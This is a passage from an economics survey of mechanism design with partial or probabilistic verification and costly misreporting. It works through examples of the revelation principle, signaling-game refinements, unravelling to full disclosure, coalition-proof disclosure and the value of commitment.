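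The direction of the permitted lies matters as much here as it did for the nested range condition. Verification is symmetric if θ can report θ′ whenever θ′ can report θ, for example when an inspector accepts any figure within a fixed distance of the true one. *Truthfulness Flooded Domains and the Power of Verification for Mechanism Design* (2015) finds symmetric verification "essentially useless in virtually all domains" and attributes this to chains of small lies along which the agents' preferences change consistently.

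Suppose a buyer can misstate his value for a good by at most $1 per unit in either direction, and the seller offers more of the good to buyers who report higher values. If a buyer with a value of $4 per unit does not want to claim $5, the extra quantity is not worth the extra charge to him, so it is not worth it to a buyer with a value of $3 either. If the $3 buyer also does not want to claim $4, he would have no reason to claim $5 even if the seller's checks allowed it. Blocking large lies therefore gives the seller no new truthful mechanisms, because deterring the small ones already deters the large ones.

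### Trade that needs verification

Checks and payments together can achieve what payments alone cannot. For example, Singh and Wittman show that partial verification can make trade efficient, so that the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

In Myerson's example, a seller values an object at $0 or $80 and a buyer values it at $20 or $100, with each value equally likely. Suppose they are to trade whenever the buyer values the object more. A $20 buyer will pay at most $20, and an $80 seller will accept no less than $80. Let P be the price when a $0 seller meets a $100 buyer. The $0 seller expects at most ½ × ($20 + P) from honesty and at least ½ × $80 from claiming to value the object at $80, so honesty requires P to be at least $60. The $100 buyer can claim a value of $20 and buy from the $0 seller for at most $20, so honesty is as good as this lie only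 if P is at most $40. No price meets both conditions, and payments between people who do not trade would not help.

Now suppose that a seller must show evidence to claim a value of $80, such as a written offer from another buyer, and a $0 seller has none. The requirement that P be at least $60 disappears. The mediator can set a price of $20 for the $0 seller and the $20 buyer, $40 for the $0 seller and the $100 buyer, and $80 for the $80 seller and the $100 buyer. If the $100 buyer is honest, he expects a profit of

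½ × ($100 − $40) + ½ × ($100 − $80) = $40.

If he claims a value of $20, he buys only from the $0 seller and expects a gain of ½ × ($100 − $20) = $40, so lying does not help him. Every efficient trade takes place, although only one trader's claims need evidence and the mediator adds no money.

Koessler and Perez Richet (2019) show in *Evidence reading mechanisms* that when agents have evidence and each agent's value depends only on what that agent knows, payments that sum to zero and leave nobody worse off can implement the efficient allocation. They extend the result to single-object auctions and two-person trade in which one person's value depends on what another knows.

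### When each lie has a cost

Economists began to study costly lies soon after Green and Laffont's article. Deneckere and Severinov describe Lacker and Weinberg's 1989 idea that a lie may need physical support. For example, a sharecropper who underreports the harvest has to hide some of the grain and pay to store it. Maggi and Rodríguez-Clare showed in 1995 that the designer may do best to let the agent bear some of these costs instead of deterring every lie.

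Kephart and Conitzer ask when a designer facing costly lies can still consider only truthful mechanisms. In their model, an agent of type a incurs a cost c(a, b) to report b, and a truthful report costs nothing. If every cost is zero, this is ordinary mechanism design, and if every cost is either zero or infinite, it is Green and Laffont's model. Positive, finite costs cover cases like a teenager who buys a fake driving licence or a borrower who uses tricks to raise his credit score.

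They illustrate the problem with a seller whose crate of produce is fresh, decent or rotten. The buyer judges the crate by its appearance, which the seller can change with dyes and scents at these costs:

| True condition | Cost to look fresh | Cost to look decent | Cost to look rotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decent | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotten | 30 | 10 | 0 |

A sale is worth 20 to the seller, and the buyer wants to accept fresh and decent crates. If she accepts any crate that looks decent, the seller of a rotten one will spend 10 on dye to make the sale, so she should accept only crates that look fresh. The seller of a decent crate will then spend 10 to make it look fresh, but the seller of a rotten one won't spend the 30 needed to do the same. This is the same rule as the college's, except that the useful lie now uses up resources.

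### Four versions of the revelation principle

When lying is costly, a mechanism in which agents report honestly may produce the same outcomes as one in which they lie, but change what agents pay or how well off they are. Kephart and Conitzer therefore give four conditions, and which one applies depends on what the honest mechanism must preserve. If that condition holds for every pair of different types a and b and every report x, the revelation principle holds whatever the outcomes and the agents' preferences. Otherwise, some outcomes and preferences require a lie.

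| What must stay the same | Necessary and sufficient condition |
|---|---|
| Outcomes | c(a, x) ≤ c(a, b) + c(b, x), or no chain of finite-cost lies leads from b to a |
| Outcomes and utilities | c(a, x) ≤ c(a, b) + c(b, x) |
| Outcomes and payments | If c(b, x) is finite, then c(a, b) ≥ c(a, x) |
| Outcomes, payments and utilities | All costs are zero or infinite, and the nested range condition holds |

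The condition for preserving outcomes and utilities is the triangle inequality, c(a, x) ≤ c(a, b) + c(b, x) for all a, b and x, where c(a, x) is the cost to type a of reporting x. Suppose type b used to report x at a cost of c(b, x). In the honest mechanism b reports b, which costs nothing, so the designer can charge b an extra c(b, x) and leave it exactly as well off as before. Another type a that imitates b now bears the cost c(a, b) and pays the extra charge, for a total of c(a, b) + c(b, x). In the old mechanism, a could have imitated b at a cost of c(a, x) and chose not to. If the new total is at least as large, a still has no reason to imitate b.

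If payments must stay the same, the designer cannot add this charge, so a's cost of reporting b must be at least as high as its cost of reporting x. In Kephart and Conitzer's basic model, the same condition applies when there are no payments.

If utilities may change, the designer can also keep type a honest by paying it more for reporting a. Other types may then want to report a, so they need extra payments too. This works unless the chain of extra payments reaches type b, because paying b more makes imitating it more attractive again.

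The lying costs in the crate example violate the triangle inequality. If a is rotten, b is decent and x is fresh, lying directly from a to x costs 30, while going through b costs 10 + 10 = 20. A decent crate can also look rotten at no cost, so a chain leads back from b to a, and even the weakest of the four conditions fails.

With the numbers above, the buyer can still make honesty possible by charging 10 to accept a crate that looks decent and nothing for one that looks fresh. The seller of a rotten crate would then gain 20 − 10 − 10 = 0 by making it look decent, and the seller of a decent crate keeps 10, as before. But suppose that a sale is worth 25 to the seller of a rotten crate and only 12 to the seller of a decent one, perhaps because decent crates are easy to sell elsewhere. The charge would have to be at least 15 to deter the seller of a rotten crate from making it look decent, and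 at most 12 to keep the seller of a decent crate from making it look rotten, so no charge can do both. The buyer can still get decent crates and avoid rotten ones by accepting only crates that look fresh, because 12 exceeds the 10 it costs to improve a decent crate, and 25 is less than the 30 it costs to disguise a rotten one.

In Kephart and Conitzer's other main example, agents lie by travelling. A city decides which food to stock in each of its four districts' food banks, and residents can pay to travel to another district's food bank. The city wants North's residents to eat fibre, which they value at 1, and West's to eat protein. But North's residents value protein at 9 and can reach West for 2, so they would travel there for a net benefit of 7. The city can prevent this by paying them 6 to stay at home, which raises their benefit from staying to 7 as well. Nobody from another district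 can reach North to collect the payment, so the city loses nothing by considering only mechanisms under which everyone stays at home.

If the city also wants every district to be equally well off, it cannot give a large payment to North alone. The best plan under which nobody travels scores 30 on the city's scale. A plan that sends West's residents to South for their protein scores 35, because people from North cannot reach South. West's residents spend 2 on the journey, and the payment of 2 that comes with the food at South covers this.

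The general version of Kephart and Conitzer's model also covers signals that do not name types, such as levels of education. The designer assigns a signal to each type and asks whether it is enough to consider mechanisms in which every type sends its assigned signal. Let c(a, b) now be the cost to a of sending b's assigned signal. Since b may have to pay for its own signal too, the triangle inequality becomes

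c(a, x) ≤ c(a, b) + c(b, x) − c(b, b).

If payments must stay the same, the condition is that c(a, b) − c(a, a) ≥ c(a, x) − c(a, y) for every signal y whenever c(b, x) is finite. If utilities must also stay the same, every signal a type can send must cost that type the same amount, and the signals must satisfy a version of the nested range condition.

### Asking again, or asking for a particular signal

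Deneckere and Severinov found that a designer can deter even lies that cost little by asking the same question many times. Suppose an agent could gain 20 from a lie that costs 3. If the designer asks for the agent's type seven times and each false answer costs 3, lying costs 21, which is more than the agent gains. When there are finitely many types and every lie costs something, the designer can achieve any aim this way, at no cost to honest agents.

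When very small lies cost almost nothing, the designer cannot deter every lie. It can still get arbitrarily close to any sufficiently smooth aim by collecting many reports, some of them false, while keeping the total cost of lying arbitrarily small. All this depends on each statement having its own cost. That is plausible for someone who feels uncomfortable whenever they lie, but a seller who pays 10 to dye a crate can show it seven times without paying again.

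The designer can also separate claims from costly signals, as Bull and Watson separated claims from evidence. The agent states its type in words, and the designer then asks for the signal that this type would have sent in the original mechanism. *Score-based mechanisms* therefore argues that Myerson's general 1982 principle applies to costly misreporting. Kephart and Conitzer accept that the principle holds in this weak sense, but find it of little use because it does not identify which signal each type should send.

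### Tests that a liar may pass

Many checks make lies risky rather than costly. A website that verifies student status for discounts, for example, will reject most false claims but accept a few. Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues, in *Mechanism Design: From Partial to Probabilistic Verification*, studied checks that catch a liar only with some probability. They took these probabilities as given and considered only truthful mechanisms.

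Ball and Kattwinkel argue that such probabilities depend on what the designer asks for. For example, how easily someone can pass for a student on a website depends on whether the site requires a student card or the name of a lecturer. Their model therefore starts from a set of pass–fail tests. The agent reports a type, the designer chooses a test, and the agent decides whether to try. If type θ tries, it passes test τ with probability π(τ | θ). Any agent can fail a test on purpose, just as people can withhold evidence.

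To choose a test for type θ, the designer wants one that θ passes relatively easily compared with everyone else. Ball and Kattwinkel call τ more θ-discerning than another test ψ if the designer can convert results on τ into results on ψ in a way that is fair to θ and no better than fair to other types. The designer counts a pass on τ as a pass on ψ with probability k1, and a failure on τ as a pass on ψ with probability k0, where k1 ≥ k0. The conversion must satisfy

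π(τ | θ)k1 + (1 − π(τ | θ))k0 = π(ψ | θ),

and for every other type θ′ the corresponding sum must be no greater than π(ψ | θ′).

For example, suppose fluent speakers pass language test A with probability 0.8 and test B with probability 0.4, while beginners pass A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.3. If an employer uses A but honours only half of the passes, fluent speakers succeed with probability 0.4, the same as on B, and beginners succeed with probability 0.1, lower than on B. The employer can therefore use A to achieve anything it could achieve by giving B to those who claim to be fluent.

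A test is most θ-discerning if it is more θ-discerning than every other available test. If every type has such a test, the designer can assign it to anyone who claims to be that type, whatever the designer's aim. Ball and Kattwinkel then summarise the set of tests by an authentication rate, α(θ′ | θ), the probability that type θ passes the test assigned to θ′. For each report, the designer only has to choose one outcome for passing and one for failing.

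### The older conditions as special cases

Suppose honest agents always pass, so α(θ | θ) = 1. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that a table of authentication rates describes most-discerning tests if and only if

α(θ3 | θ1) ≥ α(θ2 | θ1) × α(θ3 | θ2) for all types θ1, θ2 and θ3.

If a weak applicant passes for middling half the time, and a middling applicant passes for strong half the time, a weak applicant must pass for strong at least a quarter of the time. If all the probabilities are 0 or 1, the inequality reduces to the nested range condition, which requires that θ1 can pass for θ3 whenever θ1 can pass for θ2 and θ2 can pass for θ3.

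Bull and Watson's normality can also be stated in terms of tests. If each test asks for one item of evidence, an item is maximal for θ exactly when the test that asks for it is most θ-discerning. The college's middling applicants have no maximal document, so they have no single best test. Ball and Kattwinkel conclude that the revelation principle fails in Green and Laffont's model because one test is fixed for each type in advance, when the right test depends on what the mechanism is meant to achieve.

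The condition also matches Kephart and Conitzer's triangle inequality if we define the cost of a lie as −ln α, since multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding their logarithms. But a low chance of passing deters a lie only if failing is worse than telling the truth. This depends on the outcomes the designer chooses, whereas the cost of a dye does not depend on the buyer's rule.

### Selling one object with an imperfect test

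Ball and Kattwinkel apply their model to a seller whose customers belong to market segments with different values for the product. The seller can test which segment a buyer belongs to, but segments with similar values are harder to tell apart. A buyer who fails the test pays nothing and gets nothing.

Suppose buyers' values are spread evenly between $0 and $100, the product costs nothing to make, and a buyer who misstates their value by d dollars passes a test with probability e^(−d/100). A $10 lie then succeeds 90% of the time and a $50 lie 61% of the time. Without tests, the seller earns the most by charging everyone $50. Half of the buyers will pay that, so revenue averages $25 per potential buyer.

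To find the best mechanism with tests, Ball and Kattwinkel calculate the virtual value of each segment, meaning the extra revenue from selling to it after allowing for its effect on the prices that higher segments will pay. If f is the density of values and θ̄ the highest value, the virtual value is

φ(θ) = θ − (1/f(θ)) ∫ α(θ | ξ) f(ξ) dξ, with the integral running from θ to θ̄.

The part subtracted from θ reflects the temptation for each higher segment ξ to claim to be θ. In Myerson's classic formula every such claim succeeds, so α is 1 throughout. Here each claim counts only in proportion to its chance of success. Measured in hundreds of dollars, the virtual value in this example is

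φ(θ) = θ − 1 + e^(−(1 − θ)),

which is zero at θ = 0.433. The seller should therefore sell to everyone with a value of at least $43.29, at prices that rise with the value:

| Buyer's value | Price | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $43.29 | $43.29 | $0 |
| $60 | $44.61 | $15.39 |
| $80 | $49.27 | $30.73 |
| $100 | $56.71 | $43.29 |

A buyer with a value of $100 could claim $99 and save about 43 cents. But this lie has a 1% chance of failing, and the buyer would then lose a purchase that brings a gain of about $43. The expected loss is also about 43 cents, so the lie brings no net gain. Larger lies do worse. Claiming $43.29 would save more than $13 but succeed only 57% of the time, so the expected gain would be about $32 instead of $43.29.

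Average revenue rises from $25 to $27.20, and 57% of buyers get the product instead of half. Buyers with values between $43.29 and about $82 are better off than under the single price of $50, while those with higher values pay more. With a test ten times as sharp, so that a $10 lie succeeded only 37% of the time, the seller would serve everyone with a value above about $10, charge up to $90 and earn about $41.50 on average. With a perfect test, the seller could charge every buyer their full value and earn $50 on average. As tests improve, the best mechanism changes smoothly from the single price to full-value pricing. In auctions, the revenue-maximising rule favours bidders whose values the seller can check more precisely.

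The seller gains only modestly from the weaker test because the buyer can walk away. Suppose the seller could take a $100 deposit and keep it if the buyer failed the test. Understating by $1 would then save the buyer at most $1 and add a 1% chance of losing $100, and larger lies would be even worse for the buyer. The seller could charge every buyer their full value with the same weak test, and honest buyers would always get their deposits back. Ball and Kattwinkel rule out such deposits by assumption, because with arbitrarily severe punishments, a test that sometimes catches liars is essentially as good as one that always does.

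## What may others believe about a player who sends an unexpected message?

In the examples so far, the designer announces in advance what will follow each message, including messages that nobody sends in equilibrium. Many people who receive evidence make no such announcement. An employer, for example, reads an applicant's documents, judges what the applicant is worth and makes an offer based on that judgment. An applicant considering showing her something unexpected therefore has to predict what she would conclude from it.

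Economists model this as a game between a sender, who knows their own type θ and chooses a message from M(θ), and a receiver, who sees the message and then acts. Let p(θ) be the probability of type θ before any message, and σ(m | θ) the probability that type θ sends message m. Bayes' rule gives the receiver's belief after m as

P(θ | m) = p(θ)σ(m | θ) / Σ p(θ′)σ(m | θ′),

where the sum runs over all types θ′. If no type sends m in equilibrium, the formula gives 0/0 and leaves the belief open. Economists call a belief about the sender after such a message an off-path belief.

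The receiver's beliefs after an unexpected message matter because each type compares its equilibrium message with the others it could send. An equilibrium may survive only because the receiver would draw an unfavorable conclusion about the type of anyone who deviated. Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, observe that signaling games typically have many equilibria for this reason, and that restricting beliefs after unexpected messages can eliminate many unintuitive ones. Such a restriction is called a refinement.

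### A certificate that only the high type holds

Suppose an applicant is worth either 1 or 0 to an employer, with equal probability. The high type has a certificate and can show it or stay silent, while the low type can only stay silent. The employer pays what she expects the applicant to be worth, and the applicant wants as much pay as possible.

In one Nash equilibrium, both types stay silent. The employer pays 1/2 to a silent applicant and plans to pay nothing to anyone who shows the certificate, so the high type prefers silence. This plan doesn't reduce the employer's payoff because nobody shows the certificate.

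The plan stops making sense once an applicant shows the certificate. Only the high type can show it, so the employer must conclude that the applicant is worth 1 and pay 1. The high type will therefore show the certificate, and the employer will pay nothing to a silent applicant. No other equilibrium of this kind exists, because the low type is always silent and so silence can never earn more than 1/2.

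This conclusion requires very little theory. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the receiver must hold some belief after every message and respond as well as she can given that belief. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 2* of an MIT course on game theory, defines a belief as a probability distribution over the points in the game where the player might be. The game has no point at which a low type has shown the certificate, so the employer cannot believe that she is at one. In general, a receiver who sees m must put all her probability on types that can send m. If both types could send every message, this requirement would not rule out any beliefs.

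### What changes if the low type could show it at a ruinous cost

Harsanyi's device instead lets the low type show the certificate but subtracts a prohibitive amount, here 10, from its payoff if it does. The Nash equilibria are the same as before, because the low type never gives up 10 to gain at most 1, and a Nash equilibrium doesn't restrict the employer's response to a certificate that nobody shows. However, the standard definitions of the refinements give different answers for the two versions of the game.

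Sequential equilibrium, which Kreps and Wilson introduced in 1982, is one of the most widely used refinements. It starts from strategies in which every player takes every available action with positive probability, so that Bayes' rule always determines beliefs. Equilibrium beliefs must be the limit of these beliefs as the probabilities of unintended actions, or "trembles", shrink to zero.

When the low type has no certificate, only the high type can show one by mistake, so the employer always believes that its holder is worth 1. When the low type can show it at a cost, both types can make the mistake. Suppose the low type does so with probability ε and the high type with probability ε². The employer's belief that she is facing the high type is then

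ε² / (ε² + ε) = ε / (1 + ε),

which goes to zero with ε. She therefore pays nothing for the certificate, and the equilibrium in which both types stay silent survives. The definition allows this even though the mistake would cost the low type 10, because it does not restrict which mistakes are more likely.

Wolitzky warns that whether an outcome is a sequential equilibrium can depend on how the game is written down, because this determines which trembles are possible. *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, by Hillas and Kohlberg, gives an example in which a player chooses among three options and a certain outcome is a sequential equilibrium. That outcome is no longer one if the player first decides whether to take one of the options, and only then chooses between the other two.

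The silent equilibrium fails again if the employer never believes that anyone has taken a strictly dominated action, meaning one that is worse than some other action whatever she does. Showing the certificate is strictly dominated for the low type, who gets at most 1 − 10 = −9 from showing it and at least 0 from silence. The employer must therefore believe that anyone who shows it is the high type.

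Under Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion, the receiver should rule out a type as the sender of an unexpected message if even the most favourable response would leave that type worse off than in equilibrium. This applies only if some other type remains possible. In the silent equilibrium the low type gets 1/2, so the criterion rules it out whenever the certificate costs it more than 1/2. Dominance rules it out only when the cost is above 1.

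Proper equilibrium, which Myerson introduced in 1978, instead restricts the trembles. If one mistake costs a player more than another, it must be infinitely less likely. To apply this here, suppose that the applicant chooses a complete plan before learning their type, which economists call the ex ante normal form of the game. (The definition requires a finite game, so let the employer pay in steps of 0.01.) With a as the pay for silence and b as the pay for showing the certificate, the plans are worth:

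| Plan | Applicant's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Neither type shows the certificate | a |
| Only the high type shows it | ½a + ½b |
| Only the low type shows it | ½a + ½(b − 10) |
| Both types show it | b − 5 |

It is better by 5 for only the high type to show the certificate than for only the low type to show it, whatever the employer pays. It is also better by at least 4.5 than for both types to show it. The low type must therefore show the certificate by mistake infinitely less often than the high type does, so the employer pays 1 for the certificate and the silent equilibrium fails.

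This argument depends on comparing the mistakes of different types. If the theorist treats the two types as separate players, properness compares each type's mistakes only with that type's own alternatives, and the silent equilibrium survives. The argument also requires a large enough cost, and how large depends on the prior. Suppose 99% of applicants are high types, so that silence earns 0.99, and the employer would pay nothing for the certificate. Before applicants learn their type, a plan to show the certificate only if they are the high type loses 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.98 on average, while a plan to show it only if they are the low type loses 0.01 × (0.99 + 10) = 0.11. The low type's mistake now loses less, so the silent equilibrium is proper unless the cost is above about 97. Dominance and the intuitive criterion still reject it at a cost of 10.

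Wolitzky also points out that people may try harder to avoid worse mistakes, but this should make those mistakes rarer, not infinitely rarer. A later lecture in the same MIT course lists ways to avoid the problem, such as assuming that the receiver observes messages with some noise, so that no message is unexpected.

The two descriptions of evidence therefore agree on Nash equilibria but not on every refinement. This difference doesn't affect Strausz's results, because he applies Harsanyi's device to a single agent who faces a rule fixed in advance, so nobody's response to that agent depends on a belief. But in a game where the receiver decides for herself, a theorist who models unavailable messages as available "at a ruinous cost" and then looks for sequential equilibria will admit some that the evidence should exclude. Deleting the ruinous actions before considering trembles solves the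 problem.

The revelation principle can also fail for sequential equilibrium in games without evidence. Gerardi and Myerson (2005), in *Sequential Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Communication*, study players who report their types to a mediator and receive recommended actions, when some combinations of types are impossible. A lie may then lead to a recommendation that honest reports could never produce, and whether the recipient should obey it depends on who they think lied. In one example, two such recommendations are worth obeying only under different beliefs, but a direct mechanism produces the same belief after both. Giving the other player more messages than types solves this. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, find a similar failure in games with several stages, where the mediator may need an extra message that promises a player a "free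 pass". A player with a free pass has no reason to hide a mistake, which lets another player hold a belief that would otherwise be unjustified. The principle still holds for sequential equilibrium if there is only one agent, or if the players have private information or hidden actions but not both. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021) explains in its conclusion that it avoids sequential equilibrium mainly because the revelation principle can fail for it.

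### Suspecting the worst

In the certificate example, the employer who sees no certificate correctly suspects the low type. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom found in 1981 that the same reasoning can reveal everything a sender knows, however many types there are.

Suppose a product's quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, with equal probability. The seller can prove any true statement about it, and the buyer pays the quality she expects. If every seller stayed silent, the price would be 3. But a seller of quality 5 can prove it and get 5, so in any equilibrium that seller must get 5, and no seller of lower quality can send the same message. A seller of quality 4 cannot pass for 5, and would not accept less than 4, since they can prove their quality. The same argument applies to 3 and then to 2, until only quality 1 remains. Economists call this unravelling, and it leads to full disclosure in every equilibrium.

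Full disclosure requires the buyer to be sceptical of unexpected messages. Whatever the seller shows, the buyer assumes the lowest quality that could have shown it, so a seller who proves "3 or 5" is treated as having quality 3. The seller then does best by ruling out every quality below the true one, and doesn't need to rule out higher ones. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome in such a game exactly when each type can prove something that no lower type can, such as "at least 4" for a seller of quality 4.

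If the receiver can only accept or reject, scepticism still supports full disclosure, but it is no longer the only equilibrium. Suppose the price is fixed at 2.5 and the buyer decides only whether to buy. If nobody proves anything, she expects a quality of 3 and buys. A seller whose quality is 5 could prove it but would gain nothing.

In other cases the receiver has a good reason not to suspect the worst. With the evidence structure that Dye introduced, some senders have nothing to show. Suppose companies' values are spread evenly between $0 and $100, and half the companies, regardless of value, can prove theirs to investors. Investors who see no proof will pay the average value of companies that have none and companies that are hiding it. Companies hide their proof when their value is below this price, so the price v\* must satisfy

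v\* = E[v | the company has no proof, or v ≤ v\*],

which gives about $41.42. If every company could prove its value but doing so cost $10, companies worth less than $20 would stay silent, and investors would pay $10 for a silent company.

Limits on how much a sender can show can also allow different conventions. In an example that Ben-Porath and colleagues base on work by Fishman and Hagerty, a seller's product has several features, each good or bad, and the seller has time to demonstrate only one. If there are three features, each equally likely to be good or bad, and the seller demonstrates a good one at random, the buyer will expect 12/7, or about 1.71, good features. But if sellers always demonstrate their first good feature, the buyer will expect two good features when she sees the first, 1.5 when she sees the second and one when she sees the third. Both conventions are equilibria with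 the same available evidence.

Escudé (2024), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, finds that full disclosure can return even with incomplete evidence when the sender secretly chooses what to learn about a state that is either high or low. This requires a message that earns the sender more than the receiver's initial belief would, even if she interprets it as sceptically as possible. A sender who can send a favourable message after a moderately good finding has no reason to look for a better finding that leads to the same message. Findings must average out to the initial belief, so aiming for moderately good ones lets the sender send favourable messages more often. The receiver expects this and assumes the weakest finding that permits the message. She therefore learns everything the sender found out, though the sender may have chosen to remain partly ignorant.

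### Finding a type to suspect

The worst quality is easy to identify when every seller wants to seem better, but in other settings different types want others to believe different things. *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) gives a test for such cases. The test covers any number of players who disclose evidence publicly before they act.

Suppose everyone else believes that a player of type t is really of type s, and acts on that belief. If t would do better than when the others know the truth, t wants to masquerade as s. A worst-case type for a set of types is a member of the set that no other member wants to masquerade as. Hagenbach and colleagues prove that full disclosure is an equilibrium in which others attribute every unexpected message to a single type if and only if, for every player:

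1. for each message, the types that can send it include a worst-case type; and
2. each type has a message of its own, different from every other type's, for which it is a worst-case type among those that can send it.

The analysis covers only equilibria in which players who are certain of everyone's types always act as they would if those types were known. In the certificate example, only the low type wants to masquerade, so it is the worst-case type for silence. Only the high type can show the certificate.

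The test also works for the college that wants to admit middling and strong applicants but not weak ones. Suppose applicants can write anything on the form and attach one document. Only weak applicants want to pass as another type. They can show e1 or e2, so the college suspects that an applicant is weak when it sees either document. Middling and strong applicants show e3 and state their type truthfully, because neither has a reason to lie. Full disclosure is therefore possible even though the evidence satisfies neither the nested range condition nor normality. Conversely, Hagenbach and colleagues give an example with normal evidence in which full disclosure is impossible, because one type cannot separate itself from another that wants to imitate it.

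Full disclosure can fail when types want to masquerade as one another in a circle. In the interpreter example, the French speaker wants the agency to think they speak Spanish, and the Spanish speaker wants it to think they speak French. Both can stay silent, so silence has no worst-case type. If neither could stay silent, each would have to reveal their language, so allowing more messages can reduce disclosure. When there are no circles, every set of types has a worst-case type. Full disclosure then requires only the second condition, and extra messages do not prevent it.

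Without a worst-case type, the receiver may still deter silence by remaining unsure of the sender's type. In one of Hagenbach and colleagues' examples, an official can choose policy A, policy B or the status quo. An expert has evidence favouring A or B and a hidden bias towards A or B, and all four combinations are equally likely. The official gets 1 from the policy that the evidence favours, the expert gets 1 from the policy they are biased towards, and each gets −1 from the other policy.

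An expert whose evidence goes against their bias wants the official to believe the opposite of what it shows. There are two such types, and between them they want to pass for all the other types and for each other. If the official attributed silence to any single type, she would therefore give some expert a reason to stay silent. But if she responds to silence by believing that A and B are equally likely to be right, she can keep the status quo, provided it is worth at least 0 to her. Experts will then show their evidence if they dislike the status quo even more than the policy they oppose. Full disclosure is therefore sometimes possible even when the worst-case test fails.

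### When suspicion has no basis

The suspicion can pass the test and still be unreasonable. Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, object to the common practice of selecting the receiver's best equilibrium, because that equilibrium can depend on her interpreting silence arbitrarily.

In their example, a centrist incumbent runs for re-election and learns whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would suit the country better. Both are equally likely. The incumbent can prove which challenger is better or stay silent, and cares only about winning. The voter gets 1 from the better challenger, 0 from the other and 0.9 from the incumbent. If both types stay silent, she re-elects the incumbent.

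There is also an equilibrium in which she always learns the truth and elects the better challenger. She treats silence as a strong sign that, say, the right-wing challenger is better, and would elect that challenger if the incumbent said nothing. The incumbent loses either way, and so is willing to reveal the facts. This equilibrium passes Hagenbach and colleagues' test, since neither type gains by being mistaken for the other. The intuitive criterion does not reject it either, because both types would gain equally if they stayed silent and won.

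Gieczewski and Titova think this equal gain makes the voter's suspicion implausible. The incumbent could tell her, "I would stay silent whichever challenger was better, so you can't learn anything from my silence." Both types would benefit if she believed this, and it would be true if both stayed silent. She should then keep her original belief and re-elect the incumbent.

Their model allows any message sets M(θ) and any sender whose payoff depends only on the receiver's belief, not on the sender's type. Off-path beliefs must be feasible, meaning that some sender strategy could produce them. The receiver therefore gives no weight to types that cannot send the message and can't rule out a type that has no other message. For example, an employer who sees no certificate can never be sure that she is facing the high type.

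An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no group of types could all gain by announcing a different strategy that only they would be able and willing to follow. The receiver must interpret the announcement correctly, and each member must get the same payoff. The group's members are different types that a single sender might be, so they don't coordinate. The announcement describes what the receiver should infer.

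The main theorem states that an equilibrium is coalition-proof if and only if the following procedure can produce it. The procedure starts with all the types and considers each group that could earn a common payoff using messages that nobody outside the group can send. It removes a group with the highest payoff, then repeats with the types that remain. At each step, the payoff can be no higher than the previous group's and no lower than what any remaining type could secure from the most sceptical receiver. If a group of remaining types could get more than the procedure assigned, without exceeding the previous group's payoff, the types already removed would have no reason to join them, so the receiver could believe the group's announcement.

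Another of their examples has four types. Quality is high or low, and the sender also has an irrelevant characteristic, A or B. All four combinations are equally likely, and the sender can prove any true statement. The sender's payoff is

√P(high) − 8(P(A) − ½)²,

where P is the receiver's belief. The sender gains by seeming to have high quality and loses by revealing anything about the characteristic. Full disclosure is an equilibrium but gives high types −1 and low types −2. If nobody reveals anything, everyone gets √0.5, or about 0.71. High types can do better by proving only that their quality is high, which gives them 1. The procedure therefore removes the two high types first, and the two low types are left with 0. The average payoff is only 0.5, so coalition-proofness does not simply choose the sender's favourite equilibrium.

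Sometimes no equilibrium is coalition-proof. Suppose type 1 can send a or b, type 2 can send only a, and type 3 can send only b. Types 1 and 2 get 0.5 each if they both send a, and types 1 and 3 get 0.4 each if they both send b. Without type 1, type 2 gets 0 and type 3 gets 0.9. In the only equilibrium, type 1 sends b, but types 1 and 2 would both gain by announcing that they will send a. Only type 3 would then send b, which would give a payoff of 0.9, so type 1 would want to switch back to b. Gieczewski and Titova prove that such a failure requires at least three types.

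They also identify a condition, called betweenness, that guarantees a coalition-proof equilibrium for any message sets. It requires that when the receiver's belief is a mixture of two others, the sender's payoff lies between the payoffs from those two. The election violates it, because certainty about either challenger gives the incumbent 0, while uncertainty gives 1. The certificate example satisfies it, because the employer pays the average. When betweenness holds and the message sets satisfy the nested range condition, types cannot all gain by making themselves indistinguishable to the receiver, so the objection to the receiver's favourite equilibrium no longer applies. If the conditions in Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) also hold, the best outcome the receiver could get by committing to a rule in advance is coalition-proof.

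## When does a decision-maker gain nothing by committing in advance to a rule?

A receiver who can announce a rule and be sure to keep it usually does better than one who can't, but when senders have evidence, she often gains nothing from this power to commit. She never does worse, because she can always announce what she would have done anyway. Commitment can help a seller, for example. If her product costs nothing to make, she may earn the most by charging $50 and refusing to bargain, but once a buyer has declined, she would rather accept $30 than lose the sale. Buyers who expect this will decline, so she needs some way to commit to the price.

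Knowing that commitment has no value is useful even when the designer can commit. If the nested range condition fails, the best rule may be one that no truthful mechanism can replicate. But if commitment has no value, its outcome is also an equilibrium outcome of the disclosure game without commitment, in which the sender shows evidence and the receiver then chooses the action she thinks best. A theorist can therefore look for the best rule's outcome among that game's equilibria.

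The college does not need to commit in advance to its rule of admitting only applicants who show e3. Full disclosure is an equilibrium in this problem by Hagenbach and colleagues' test, so a college that judges each application on its merits can admit the same people. Finding such an equilibrium can still be hard. In the MinSAT problem, where every applicant wants a place, finding the college's best equilibrium is as hard as finding its best mechanism.

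### Accepting or rejecting a speaker

Glazer and Rubinstein were the first to ask whether commitment helps a listener who decides whether to accept a speaker. In one version of their 2004 problem, an employer wants to hire anyone with good records in at least two of three previous jobs. Her best rule is to ask the worker to name two jobs with good records, call one of the two at random, and hire the worker if that record is good.

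The employer would be willing to follow this rule without committing to it in advance. Suppose workers with one good record name that job and one other, chosen at random, and workers with three good records name any two at random. If the employer calls a named job and learns that the record is good, the probability that the worker has at least two good records is 8/11, so she wants to hire. If the record is bad, the worker cannot have two good ones, so she wants to reject. She has no reason to prefer one named job to the other, so she is willing to choose between them at random, and calling the third job would be less useful.

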